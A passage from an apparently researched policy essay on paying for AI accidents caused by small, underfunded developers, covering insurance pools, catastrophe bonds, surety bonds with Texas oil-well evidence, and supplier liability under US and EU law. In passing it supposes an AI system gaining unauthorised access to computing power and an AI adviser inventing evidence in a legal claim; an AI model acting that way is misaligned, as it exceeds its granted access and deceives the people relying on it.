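The firm in the running example has $27 million at stake, so a $100 million accident would still leave victims with $73 million of losses. Most proposals for covering larger losses start well above that level. AIUC and its co-authors sketched a scheme in which private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund would add tens of billions, and the government would back both. An isolated $100 million accident would exceed the cover that specialist insurers sell but be too small to draw on the industry fund.

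The model for that scheme is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed after insurers refused to cover nuclear power stations. Each reactor operator buys insurance from a pool called American Nuclear Insurers. If an accident costs more than this insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors have to contribute, with the government as a backstop.

The nuclear insurance layer makes operators pay for their own risk. According to Trout, the pool's engineers inspect each site and can raise its premium, and their ratings roughly match the regulator's. The pool also seems to have judged the overall danger well. Its premiums in the 1970s implied about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government study estimated one per 20,000 years. Later experience was much closer to the insurers' figure. Safety at nuclear plants has improved greatly, but it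 is hard to say how much insurers contributed, because operators also answer to a strict regulator and to one another.

The levies after an accident work differently, because each operator pays for other operators' accidents. Suppose 100 firms like the one in the running example formed a pool to pay the missing $73 million. After an accident, the other 99 would owe about $740,000 each. If every member took care, each could expect to pay $365,000 a year. With spending on its own care and insurance included, a firm's total cost would be $0.9 million, the same as its cost to society. A firm that gained less than this would close, as it should.

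But a firm's own care would not reduce its levies. If one member stopped taking care, it would add $1.1 million a year to the other members' expected bills, or about $11,000 each. None of them would pay for a proper inspection to save $11,000. The other members would be covering the careless firm's risk, and if the accident came from a fault in a model they all used, there might be nobody left to pay. CSIS raises a related objection to copying the nuclear scheme. There are only about a hundred American reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, while thousands of firms use the same few AI models in every kind of business.

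Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes similar levies for the leading AI labs. If one lab caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the others would cover the rest. Each lab's share would depend on its estimated risk, calculated from figures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman hopes that labs would watch one another and share safety research. This is more plausible among five labs than among 100 start-ups, because each of the five would bear about a quarter of any other's unpaid losses.

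One objection is that a lab might take more risks if its rivals shared the bill. Friedman's main answer is that the others should pay only after the lab responsible has run out of money. Under that rule, the scheme would make a small firm neither more careless nor more careful. The firm in the running example would lose its $3 million with or without the scheme. Friedman also suggests treating the other firms' payments as a loan, but this does nothing if the firm that owes the money is bankrupt.

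Friedman's scheme as it stands would not include small fine-tuners, so it would pay their victims nothing. If a legislature let small firms join, most would owe very little, because the formula would count their low computing bills and revenue but not whether they tested their updates or gave their agents access to bank accounts. Their victims would then be compensated, but mostly with the large labs' money.

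Investors could also provide the money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, and the AI developer pays the investors a high return each year. If a specified disaster happens, the money goes towards the losses and the investors lose it. The main advantage for victims is that the money is set aside in advance, so a bankruptcy can't stop the payment.

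The bond has to define the disaster precisely. It could pay out when a court awards damages, which would be accurate but slow. It could instead pay out when something measurable happens, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of computing power, but such an event might not match the harm to victims. Paying out when industry-wide losses pass a set amount would avoid arguments about blame, but it would weaken each developer's reason to take care.

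An independent safety index would set part of each developer's yearly payment, so riskier developers would pay more. But the bonds would be expensive. The proposal estimates that investors would want 10% to 14% a year for a bond with a 2% annual chance of losing everything. At those rates, five large labs paying $10 million each a year could raise between $350 million and $500 million. The firm in the running example would pay at least $7.3 million a year for a $73 million bond. If the same formula held at the careful firm's 0.5% risk, that firm would still pay at least $1.8 million a year, more than its entire gain from operating.

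Governments can take on these losses more cheaply because they don't need to earn a profit. After the September 11 attacks, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress agreed in the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act to share the largest losses. Weil thinks a similar arrangement could make it possible to pay for larger AI disasters. But AIUC and its co-authors warn that the terrorism scheme works as a subsidy, and they cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. The government charges insurers nothing in advance for this protection, so under a similar scheme taxpayers would bear the risk of a small AI firm's largest losses.

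*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) suggests that the government should charge developers for the risk instead. Developers would pay a fee for each training run that used more than a certain amount of computing power. The government would estimate how bad various disasters would be and survey experts, including the developers themselves, on how likely they were. To encourage honest answers, it would pay more for answers that were more common than the experts had predicted. It could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. The fees would help fund safety research.

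Like an insurance premium, the fee is due before any disaster, so it works even on firms with few assets. But it is hard to make the fee depend on how careful a developer is. Trout points out that American nuclear operators used to pay the government a fee based only on each plant's maximum power, so they could reduce it only by building a smaller plant. A fee based on computing power would have much the same flaw. It would also miss most small developers, since someone who fine-tunes Kimi K2.6 for $450 would be far below any likely threshold.

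If the government could judge care as well as a good insurer, it could cover the missing $73 million for the firm in the running example, charging $0.365 million a year if the firm took care and $1.46 million if it didn't. Together with the private insurance, this would have the same effect as a $100 million requirement with an insurer that could observe care, so the firm would take care and stay open. If the government charged every small developer the same fee, it would repeat the mistake of the flat-fee tank funds.

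## Requiring bonds or minimum assets

If insurers won't check small developers properly, a legislature can require the developers to put up more money of their own. Under a minimum asset rule, a firm must own at least a set sum to operate, but it keeps the money and can invest it. With a cash deposit, the firm gives the money to the regulator, or to a bank acting for the regulator, and gets it back when the firm's duties end. With a surety bond, a guarantor (the surety) promises to pay up to a fixed sum if the firm fails in a duty, and has a right to recover what it pays from the firm.

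A minimum asset rule is the easiest to evade, because a start-up can pass the test in January and spend the money by June. A deposit avoids this. The firm described earlier loses $100,000 a month and expects victims to take two years to collect. If it had to deposit the whole $3 million, taking care would be worth $45,000 a year to it instead of $9,000. But a firm can't use deposited money to pay salaries or test its updates, so few start-ups could deposit that much.

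*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes something similar for AI agents, modelled on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an owner gave a slave to trade with. The owner's liability was capped at the value of the fund. An AI agent might likewise have to hold registered capital or insurance against the damage it could do. The cap is a weakness, because an agent that could do $100 million of harm but had only a $3 million fund would be as judgment-proof as the firm in the running example.

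### How a surety bond works

In Texas, for example, the operator of an oil or gas well has to plug it with cement when it stops producing, so that it doesn't leak into groundwater. An operator with ten wells can file a single "blanket" bond of $25,000 to guarantee this work.

To apply for the bond, the operator sends a surety two years of accounts and a list of its wells. If the surety accepts, the operator pays a fee of 1% to 5% of the bond, according to *Texas Oil and Gas Blanket Bond*, a page by Axcess Surety, which sells these bonds. For this operator, the fee is between $250 and $1,250. The operator then files the bond with the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas. The commission also accepts a bank letter of credit or a cash deposit instead of a bond.

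If the operator plugs its wells, the surety pays nothing and keeps the fee. If the operator becomes insolvent and leaves the wells open, the Commission calls on the bond, the surety pays up to $25,000, and the Commission hires someone to plug them. The surety then claims the money back from the operator. Because an insolvent operator has little left, sureties often ask in advance for collateral or the owners' personal guarantees.

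An insurer expects to pay some claims and sets its premiums to cover them. A surety expects the firm to reimburse it for any claim, so, like a bank making a loan, it looks mainly at whether the firm could repay. As a result, bonds are cheap for well-funded firms, but firms with little money struggle to get them.

The bond also has to last as long as the duty it secures. Texas accepts an alternative to a bond that meets this requirement, a prepaid insurance policy for a particular well. Under *Tex. Nat. Resources Code Section 91.104*, nobody can cancel the policy, it stays in force until the well is plugged, and it pays only once the work meets the Commission's rules.

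### How much to require

In the 2005 article, Shavell assumes that the government can see a firm's assets but not its care or its gains. A minimum asset rule then keeps out the poorest firms, which take the least care and are the most likely to operate when they shouldn't. But it also keeps out some poor firms that would benefit society despite being careless. For example, a firm with the risks in the running example that gained $2.5 million a year would provide a net benefit to society of $0.5 million a year even if it took no care, and closing it would lose that benefit.

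Shavell found that some requirement is better than none only if the average gain from the activity is less than the expected harm when nobody takes care. For firms with the risks in the running example, that harm is $2 million a year. At a tenth of the risk, it would be $200,000, and a firm that gained $1.2 million would be worth keeping even if it was careless. A rule that applied to every small developer would therefore close many low-risk firms to stop a few dangerous ones.

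In this model, the best requirement is always below the full harm. If the full harm is $100 million and the regulator lowers the requirement from that to $99 million, the firms this lets in still stand to lose almost as much as the harm they could cause, so they behave almost perfectly. The few that shouldn't operate do very little net damage, while those that should operate bring a real gain.

Firms can also respond to the requirement by raising money, which Shavell's basic model leaves out. Shavell expects this option to justify a higher requirement, because fewer good firms would have to close. The requirement should still usually be less than the full harm, since raising money has a cost.

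If insurers can observe how careful a firm is, the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement, because it makes poor firms careful instead of shutting them out. If insurers can't observe this, either may be better. Shavell gives an example, restated here in millions of dollars, in which the asset requirement is better.

Four firms could each cause $100 million of harm. The probability of harm is 15% without care and 10% if the firm spends $2.49 million on care. Two of the firms have $20 million of assets and two have $50 million. In each pair, one firm gains $5 million from operating and the other gains $13 million. Care prevents $5 million of expected harm, which is more than it costs, so every firm that operates should take care. A careful firm still costs society $12.49 million, made up of $10 million of expected harm and the $2.49 million spent on care, so only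 the firms that gain $13 million should operate.

With no requirement, the two poorer firms, with $20 million each, don't take care, because it would reduce their expected damages by only $1 million. Each expects to pay $3 million in damages, so both operate, and each causes $15 million of expected harm. Together they leave society $12 million worse off. The two richer firms would take care, because it saves each of them $2.5 million, slightly more than it costs, but only the one that gains $13 million operates. An asset requirement of $50 million removes the two poorer firms and leaves that richer firm, whose operation is worth $0.51 million to society.

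If insurers can't observe how much care a firm takes, no insurance requirement does as well. The requirement would have to exceed about $86.7 million to drive out the poorer firm that gains $13 million. The richer firms would then have to buy insurance too, and the premium would leave them with less than $46.3 million to lose. Taking care would save them only about $2.3 million, so they would stop doing it.

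In Shavell's opposite example, each firm that operates has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm, however careful it is. Two-thirds of firms would gain $5 million from operating and a third would gain $15 million, so only the second group would gain more than the expected harm of $10 million and should operate. An asset requirement has to reach $50 million to deter the first group, and it also shuts out every firm in the second group with less than that. Compulsory insurance for the full $100 million would cost each firm $10 million on average, which deters the first group but lets firms in the second group operate with as little as $10 million of assets. Insurance is therefore better when the main problem is which firms operate. An asset requirement can be better when the main problem is how careful firms are and insurers can't observe their care.

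### When care limits the size of the harm

Shavell's result changes if a firm can't make an accident less likely but can make it smaller, as with the emergency shut-off described earlier. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, found that a firm then takes either the ideal amount of care or none. It takes care only if its assets are at least

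h(x*) + x*/p,

where x* is the ideal spending on care, h(x*) is the harm that remains with that care, and p is the fixed probability of an accident. For the shut-off, this gives $20 million + $0.1 million/0.02 = $25 million, the same threshold as before.

A firm with $24 million would therefore not install the shut-off and could cause the full $100 million of harm. In Shavell's model, a firm with slightly less than the ideal amount is almost as careful as it should be, so the regulator can safely let it in, but in Kim and Koh's model that may be a bad mistake. If firms just below $25 million gained less than $2 million a year on average, the best rule would ban every firm with less than $25 million.

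That would be more than the $20 million of harm a careful firm could cause. A regulator who based the requirement on an accident at a well-run firm could therefore set it too low.

Kim and Koh also found that letting firms meet the requirement with insurance works at least as well as an asset rule, and that the required amount should then be at least as high as under that rule. But the policy in their model pays its full limit after any accident, so a firm that reduces the damage keeps the difference between the payout and what it owes. Real liability insurance pays only what the firm owes, so the insurer would get most of the benefit of the shut-off. The firm would have little reason to install it unless the insurer could verify this and lower the premium.

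### The running example under a bond

The firm in the running example would take its usual precautions, which make the harm less likely, only if it had about $26.7 million at stake. It has $3 million, so if the law required $27 million, the firm would have to raise another $24 million, find a surety or close.

| What happens | Does the firm take care? | Firm's yearly result | Society's yearly result |
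|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | No | +$1.14 million | –$0.8 million |
| Investors put in $24 million | Yes | +$0.665 million, less the cost of capital | +$0.3 million, less the cost of capital |
| A surety sees care and charges for risk | Yes | +$0.665 million | +$0.3 million |
| A surety can't see care | No | +$0.66 million | –$0.8 million |
| The firm closes | – | $0 | $0 |

The firm could only keep the $24 million in safe assets, but investors would still want a return on it. The cost of capital is the return they demand beyond the interest on those assets and compensation for the chance of an accident. At 1.25% a year, it would use up the $0.3 million that the careful firm is worth to society. If it exceeded about 2.8%, or $665,000 a year, the firm would close. Venture investors expect far more than that, so the firm would probably not raise the money.

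A surety could take the firm's $3 million as collateral, which would leave $24 million of the surety's own money at risk. To cover its expected losses, it would have to charge a careful firm $0.12 million a year and a careless one $0.48 million. These fees are almost the same as the insurance premiums for a $27 million requirement, because a surety that can't get its money back is in effect an insurer. It has the same reason as an insurer to inspect the firm and the same difficulty in doing so.

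Few sureties would take that risk. The fees for Texas oil bonds apply to bonds of up to $250,000. At an annual fee of 1% to 5%, a $27 million bond would cost $270,000 to $1.35 million a year, and the careful firm could afford a fee of at most 2.9%. If the surety wanted the full amount in cash as collateral, the firm would be no better off than with a deposit. A $27 million bond requirement would therefore probably close the firm, which is better than letting it operate carelessly but worse than making it careful.

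### What bonds did to Texas oil producers

The best evidence on bonds comes from a Texas law of June 2001. Texas had required some oil and gas operators to post security since 1991, but those without a significant violation in four years could pay $100 a year instead. Operators kept abandoning wells. The new law, described in the Texas House Committee on Environmental Regulation's *Interim Report 2002* (2002), ended most exceptions. An operator had to post $2 for every foot of well depth, or a blanket bond of $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for up to 100, or $250,000 for more. Until September 2004, it could instead pay a yearly fee of 12.5% of the bond. Operators could use a $1,000 "good guy" option only if bonds weren't on sale at reasonable prices, and by early October 2002 the regulator had granted it once and refused it 22 times.

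Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the law's effects by using the way Texas phased it in. Each operator had to comply when it next renewed its yearly licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Because the regulator had assigned the renewal months, Boomhower could compare the output of firms with and without bonds in the same month.

Boomhower divided the firms into fifths by size. This section calls the smallest four-fifths "small firms". Each had revenue below about $1 million a year. The table, from Boomhower's online appendix, shows the share of established firms that left the industry in each 12-month period from March to February.

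| Size of firm | 2001–02 | 2002–03 (bonds introduced) | 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Overall, the requirement raised the exit rate by five to seven percentage points in the year it took effect. Small firms that stayed produced about 5% less oil and gas once they had a bond. Licence renewals in the three years before and after had no measurable effect on output, so the renewal itself did not cause the drop. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the lost production.

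The environmental results were much larger. Firms leaving the industry had been leaving behind about 16 unplugged wells a month, known as "orphan" wells, and the number fell to about three. Orphan wells per lease operated fell by 65% for all firms and 76% for small ones. Violations of the rules on protecting water and plugging idle wells fell by 25% overall and 33% among small firms, while large firms' violations hardly changed. Well blowouts per active drilling rig fell by 69%, although Boomhower could not reliably link blowouts to particular firms.

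Boomhower also compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana, which had no such reform. Relative to Louisiana, exits in Texas rose by 7.5 percentage points and blowouts fell by 51%, so a national shock probably doesn't explain the changes. Texas had also tightened its rules on idle wells in November 2000, which Boomhower's list of other reforms leaves out because it starts in 2001. But exits jumped more than a year after that change, and only while the bond requirement was being introduced.

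Boomhower estimates that an average orphan well causes $119,900 in damage, nearly all of it from the risk to groundwater, and warns that the figure depends on strong assumptions. On that estimate, 13 fewer orphan wells a month would prevent about $19 million in damage a year.

The bonds were much smaller than the damage. An operator with ten wells had to post only $2,500 a well, so the bond can't have made it face the full cost of abandoning them. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the price of a bond depended on an operator's finances and safety record, and the small drillers with the worst records left the business. Their departure accounts for some of the improvement. Violations also began to fall around June 2001, well before anyone had to file a bond, perhaps because operators wanted a clean record when they applied.

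By the end of June 2002, only half of operators had provided security, but they accounted for 95% of the state's production. This suggests that producers overestimated the economic damage the law would do. Their trade association had estimated that Texas would lose $60 million a year in taxes as small operators closed. The complaint about sureties was better founded. Some sureties reportedly demanded the full amount in cash as collateral, even though operators had forfeited only two bonds since 1995, worth $100,000 in all.

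Lange and Redlinger (2018) found a similar pattern after other new oil and gas regulations. Total drilling and production did not measurably change, but smaller operators produced less and left. If AI bonds had the same effect, customers might lose few services even if many small developers closed, as long as larger firms wanted to serve the same people. Larger firms are less certain to want to serve someone like Joe, whose $50 claim is too small to interest most lawyers.

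### How the Texas bonds lost their value

The Texas Natural Resources Code's *Blanket Bond* still lists the $25,000, $50,000 and $250,000 amounts the legislature chose in 2001. In the 2015 financial year, Texas collected an average of $2,707 for each abandoned well and spent $17,012 on each well it plugged, according to the law firm Graves Dougherty Hearon & Moody. By April 2026 the state had a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). Sales of old wells to weaker firms have also added to the backlog. These figures don't contradict Boomhower, who measured what firms did soon after the reform.

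The federal government waited even longer to raise its minimum bond, which stayed at $10,000 a lease from 1960 until June 2024 (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2025). In 2019 the average federal bond was worth $2,122 a well, while plugging and restoring a site cost about $71,000. The minimum is now $150,000 a lease (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2026).

Another flaw of blanket bonds is that the amount may not rise with the number of wells. According to a House Research Organization analysis, supporters of a 2003 Texas bill complained that an operator with 100 wells had to post the same $250,000 as one with 1,000. Some states now require larger bonds from companies with more wells at risk of abandonment, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026). An AI bond should likewise rise with the number of clients who depend on the service,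 and with inflation.

### Duties that a bond could secure

A bond is easier to set for plugging an oil or gas well than for the $100 million disaster in the running example. Every well eventually needs plugging, which typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Anyone can check whether the operator has done it, and if not, the state can hire someone else. The AI disaster will probably never happen. If it does, its size will depend on who was using the system, and a court may take years to decide who caused it. A bond for the full sum would tie up a great deal of money for an unlikely event, while a small one would pay only a tiny part of the loss.

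Bonds suit the smaller jobs that a developer must do when something goes wrong or when it closes. Safe shutdown is the job most like plugging a well, because most start-ups will eventually close, sell up or withdraw a product. Someone then has to stop the firm's agents, cancel their access to clients' email and bank accounts, return clients' files and warn anyone relying on the service for a deadline. If a contractor would charge $200,000 for this, a bond at the Texas rates would cost $2,000 to $10,000 a year. The regulator should release the bond only after checking that the work is complete.

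Retraining a faulty model can also be cheap, at least in computing costs, but a contractor would need the model's weights, the training data and a record of earlier changes. Boomhower quotes a warning from the Railroad Commission that junk left in a well can raise the cost of plugging it tenfold, and that records often don't show what is down there. A developer should therefore have to deposit copies of its files with a third party when it files the bond, because the surety might otherwise pay for a repair that nobody could carry out.

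Notification is different because nobody else can report an incident that only the firm knows about. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would give AI companies seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about certain dangerous incidents, according to PYMNTS. A bond could enforce this duty only as a penalty that the firm has set aside in advance. If reporting an incident would cost the firm $200,000 in lost business and the regulator would discover half of all concealed incidents, the firm would have to forfeit more than $400,000 when caught to make hiding it the more expensive choice on average. This could work for near misses, but it would do little after a disaster that was going to take all the firm's money anyway.

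A takedown bond could pay for shutting down a hosted service and moving its clients elsewhere. With open-weight models, a regulator has to act before release, because a bond couldn't fund the recall of copies people have already downloaded.

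## Making model makers and hosts liable for what small developers do

Insurance and bonds work only if a small firm can find more money before it operates. A legislature can instead make one of the firm's suppliers pay whatever the firm can't. The supplier would then have a reason to turn dangerous customers away, set conditions, monitor them or charge them more.

Economists call this residual liability, because the supplier pays only the damages still unpaid after the firm has lost everything. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) compares it with other rules and concludes that holding only customers liable is best if they can pay for all the harm they do. If customers are all alike and can't pay in full, making the manufacturer pay the shortfall is best.

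### The running example with a liable supplier

The firm in the running example can pay $3 million of a $100 million loss, so a liable supplier would owe the other $97 million. The supplier's expected cost is $1.94 million a year if the firm takes no care and $0.485 million if it does. Care therefore saves the supplier about $1.46 million a year, more than three times the $0.4 million that care costs.

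If the supplier can see whether the firm takes care, it can charge an extra $0.485 million a year if the firm is careful and $1.94 million if it is careless, so the firm takes care. A supplier that can't tell, like an insurer in the same position, has to charge $1.94 million, and the firm closes.

| What the supplier knows | Yearly surcharge | What the firm does | Firm's yearly result | Society's yearly result |
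|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier not liable | $0 | Operates without care | +$1.14 million | –$0.8 million |
| Sees care | $0.485 million | Operates with care | +$0.3 million | +$0.3 million |
| Knows the firm is dangerous but can't see care | $1.94 million if it stayed open | Closes | $0 | $0 |
| Can't tell which customers are dangerous | $19,400 | Operates without care | +$1.12 million | –$0.8 million |

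In the last row, one customer in 100 is like the firm in the example and the other 99 are harmless. The supplier spreads its expected cost over all its customers, so the dangerous firm pays a small surcharge and carries on as before. Hay and Spier found similar problems when customers differ in wealth, or when the customers who value a product most are also the most likely to do harm with it. In such cases, holding only the customers liable may work better.

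Many suppliers can sometimes see whether a customer is taking care. Suppose a supplier offers the price for careful firms to any firm that promises to take care, checks its customers at the start of the year and closes the accounts of those that broke the promise. A careless firm that escapes the check keeps $0.655 million, compared with $0.3 million for a careful one, so the supplier has to catch at least 54% of careless firms. The threat works on a poor firm because it would lose a year's income before any harm has occurred.

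The supplier doesn't need to bear the whole shortfall to have this effect. If it can see how much care the developer takes, liability for about $24 million is enough, as with insurance. Victims would then bear the rest of any larger loss.

Unlike an insurer, a model company can also repair the model. If 100 careful firms like this one used the same model and a repair halved the risk at each, the repair would save a liable model company about $24 million a year. Without liability, the company would depend on small firms to pay for the repair, and they have almost nothing to gain from it.

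Bars offer some evidence that supplier liability can reduce harm. Many American states let people injured by a drunk driver sue the bar that served the driver, who may have little money. Rammohan and colleagues reviewed the research in 2011 and found a median fall of 6.4% in alcohol-related road deaths where such laws applied. The laws make bars liable, whose staff can see that a customer is drunk and stop serving, but not breweries, which can't do either.

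### What each supplier can see and stop

A model company that sells access is in much the same position as the bartender. It receives every prompt and produces every answer, so it can refuse a request, limit how fast an agent works or suspend the account. It sees less of what happens around the model, and would have to ask whether the firm tests each update on old cases or whether clients have backups. Some customers also negotiate terms that stop the model company from keeping any record of their prompts. If the company were liable, it would probably charge more for those terms or stop offering them.

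Cloud hosts differ in how much they can see of what their customers do. A company like Together AI, which runs open-weight models for its customers, handles their prompts on its own machines and could see nearly as much as a model company. A host that only rents out chips knows who the customer is and how much computing power it uses, but usually promises not to look at the customer's data, so it has little way of knowing when it should cut the customer off, though it can do so.

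A platform that distributes models, such as Hugging Face, can scan uploaded files, test popular models and remove models built for crime. It can't track a model after someone downloads it or recover the cost of its liability from people who use the platform for free. Checking who uploads models is probably the most useful thing it could do about small developers.

The developer of an open-weight model has no contract with most of the firms that use it, so it can't inspect them, charge them or cut them off. It can only take precautions before release. It can test the model, including versions that its own staff have fine-tuned to weaken the safety training, and it can decide not to publish. Holding the developer liable may improve those decisions, but it won't make those who later fine-tune the model more careful.

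A rule that covered only companies selling access to their own models would be easy to avoid. At the rental price given earlier, eight B200 chips cost about $0.65 million a year. The firm in the running example could run a large open-weight model on them, stay careless and keep about $0.49 million, more than the $0.3 million it would keep by taking care and paying its supplier's surcharge. It could save even more by using a hosted open-weight model. The liability should fall on whichever company runs the model for the small firm, whether or not that company made it. Firms that rent bare chips or buy their own would still avoid the rule, though few small firms will buy a server that size.

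### American law

American law has no general rule that makes a supplier pay damages its customer can't pay. A victim who wants money from a model company has to show that the company itself was careless or sold a defective product. Most of this law comes from state courts and varies from state to state.

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that negligence law's duty of reasonable care already covers companies that develop and release powerful models. In one of its examples, a company releases a model without effective safeguards, and a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The company might blame the criminal. Courts tend to accept this defence if nobody could have foreseen the misuse, but AI companies have themselves warned about misuse. Even so, some courts have protected gun manufacturers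 from liability for plainly foreseeable misuse, so a model company might be liable in one state and not in another.

A negligence rule can also discourage a supplier from monitoring its customers. If a supplier noticed a dangerous customer and did nothing, victims can use its records as evidence of carelessness, but a supplier that never looked is harder to blame. Residual liability avoids this problem because the supplier pays the shortfall whether or not it monitored the customer.

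Product liability is stricter in some states than in others, and it applies only to products. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts have usually not counted software as a product unless it was part of a physical one. Even if a court did count software as a product, claims of defective design would often depend on weighing its risks against its usefulness. The newsletter Hyperdimensional traces this test to the Third Restatement, a guide for judges published in 1998, and describes it as closer to negligence than to strict liability.

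Under the same restatement, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into a product and the integration made the product defective. Suppose a start-up takes a model that has no defects and connects it to its clients' bank accounts without any spending limit. Because the danger comes from how the start-up built the product, the model company would probably owe nothing unless its engineers had helped with the design.

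The mother of a teenager who died by suicide sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her argue that Google was liable as a component maker because it had helped build its models into Character.AI's chatbot. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the claim.

Strict liability for model makers is unlikely without a new law. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts probably won't impose it if they see AI as socially useful. He still expects negligence law to encourage better testing, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior, another law professor, thinks that the leading labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that hosts and deployers may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

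How a state divides damages between two companies at fault can matter more than whether the supplier is liable at all. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole sum from either company. Many states have restricted this rule, so a defendant often pays only its own share. Suppose a jury finds the model company 10% responsible for the $100 million harm in the running example and the firm 90%. Under joint and several liability, the model company also pays the $97 million that the firm can't. If it owes only its own share, it pays $10 million, and care by the firm saves the model company only $150,000 a year, less than half of what the care costs.

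American law also gives people little protection from purely financial losses caused by a company they have had no dealings with. Someone who loses a $5,000 claim because an opponent's AI adviser invented evidence has suffered no injury or property damage, so they would find it hard to recover anything from the company that made the model.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, goes further by counting software as a product, with no exception for AI. It applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Hyperdimensional describes the EU's software liability rules as not covering AI, perhaps because the European Commission withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive in 2025.

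Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused their loss, but not that anyone was careless. The directive makes proof easier by requiring courts to presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

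The table shows who can be liable in four situations.

| What the small firm does | The small firm's liability | The other company's liability |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a product on a model it reaches through an interface | Liable for the whole product, including faults in the model | The model company is liable if the model was defective and made the product defective |
| Substantially modifies an open-weight model that a company released commercially | Liable as the manufacturer, except for faults in parts it didn't affect | The original developer is liable for faults the model already had |
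| Builds a product on open-source software released non-commercially | Liable for the whole product | The original developer is exempt |
| Supplies software that a larger manufacturer builds into a product | Liable to victims for faults in its software | The manufacturer is liable for the whole product and may have given up its right to reclaim the money |

When two companies are liable for the same harm, the victim can collect the full amount from either. If the model in the first row was defective and caused $100 million of harm, the model company could have to pay all of it and then recover at most $3 million from the start-up, which would in effect be residual liability.

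But the model company has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the start-up's product or in the instructions the start-up gave the model company. If a start-up gives a sound model access to bank accounts without setting limits, victims can collect only from the start-up. The directive therefore gives model companies a reason to improve their models but little reason to check whether their customers test updates or restrict their agents.

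A fine-tuner who substantially modifies a model "outside the manufacturer's control" becomes the manufacturer. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and either makes it more dangerous or creates a new danger. After such a modification, the original developer can argue that the fault didn't exist when it released the model.

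That argument is weaker if the original developer "authorises or consents to" the modification, because the change then counts as within its control. A model company that sells fine-tuning as a service, and so approves each customer's changes, may remain liable for the result. The courts would have to decide whether a licence that lets anybody modify an open-weight model also counts as consent.

The exemption for open-source software covers only software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, and the directive treats free distribution as commercial if it forms part of a business. A university that publishes a model is therefore probably exempt, while a company that publishes one to win customers for its paid hosting probably isn't. Where the exemption applies, the start-up alone is responsible for the model's faults, however little money it has.

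The rule in the last row of the table protects small firms that supply larger ones. A manufacturer that builds another firm's software into its product can agree by contract not to reclaim damages from that firm. The waiver is binding if the supplier was a small enterprise when it put the software on the market, meaning it had fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. The firm in the running example could qualify. The waiver leaves the loss with the company that can pay, which then has a strong reason to test the small firm's software before using it. But many manufacturers won't agree to such a waiver.

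Distributors, including some online marketplaces, can also be liable if nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month. This gives platforms a reason to know who uploaded a model, but it doesn't help victims if the uploader is a start-up with no money. When a defendant is insolvent, the directive only lets countries set up compensation schemes, preferably without public funds.

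The directive's biggest weakness as a remedy for harm caused by small developers is that it covers so little. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't purely for professional use, and the destruction or corruption of non-professional data. It doesn't cover leaks of confidential files or lost legal claims. If the $100 million in the running example came from exposing the files of 34 business clients, nobody could recover any of it under the directive, though national law might offer other claims.

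EU countries have to write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more had draft laws, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands, which were the furthest along, aimed to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven others, including France and Ireland, had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't use the directive to sue a private company and have to rely on existing national law.

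National laws will also differ on one defence that matters for AI. A company can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the fault using the scientific knowledge of the time. Reed Smith reports that Finland will still exclude this defence, while Germany will keep it for most products.

### American proposals in autumn 2026

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI's "creators are liable for what they build and generate" if safety is to be guaranteed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). On October 9, a new White House task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not specify a penalty.

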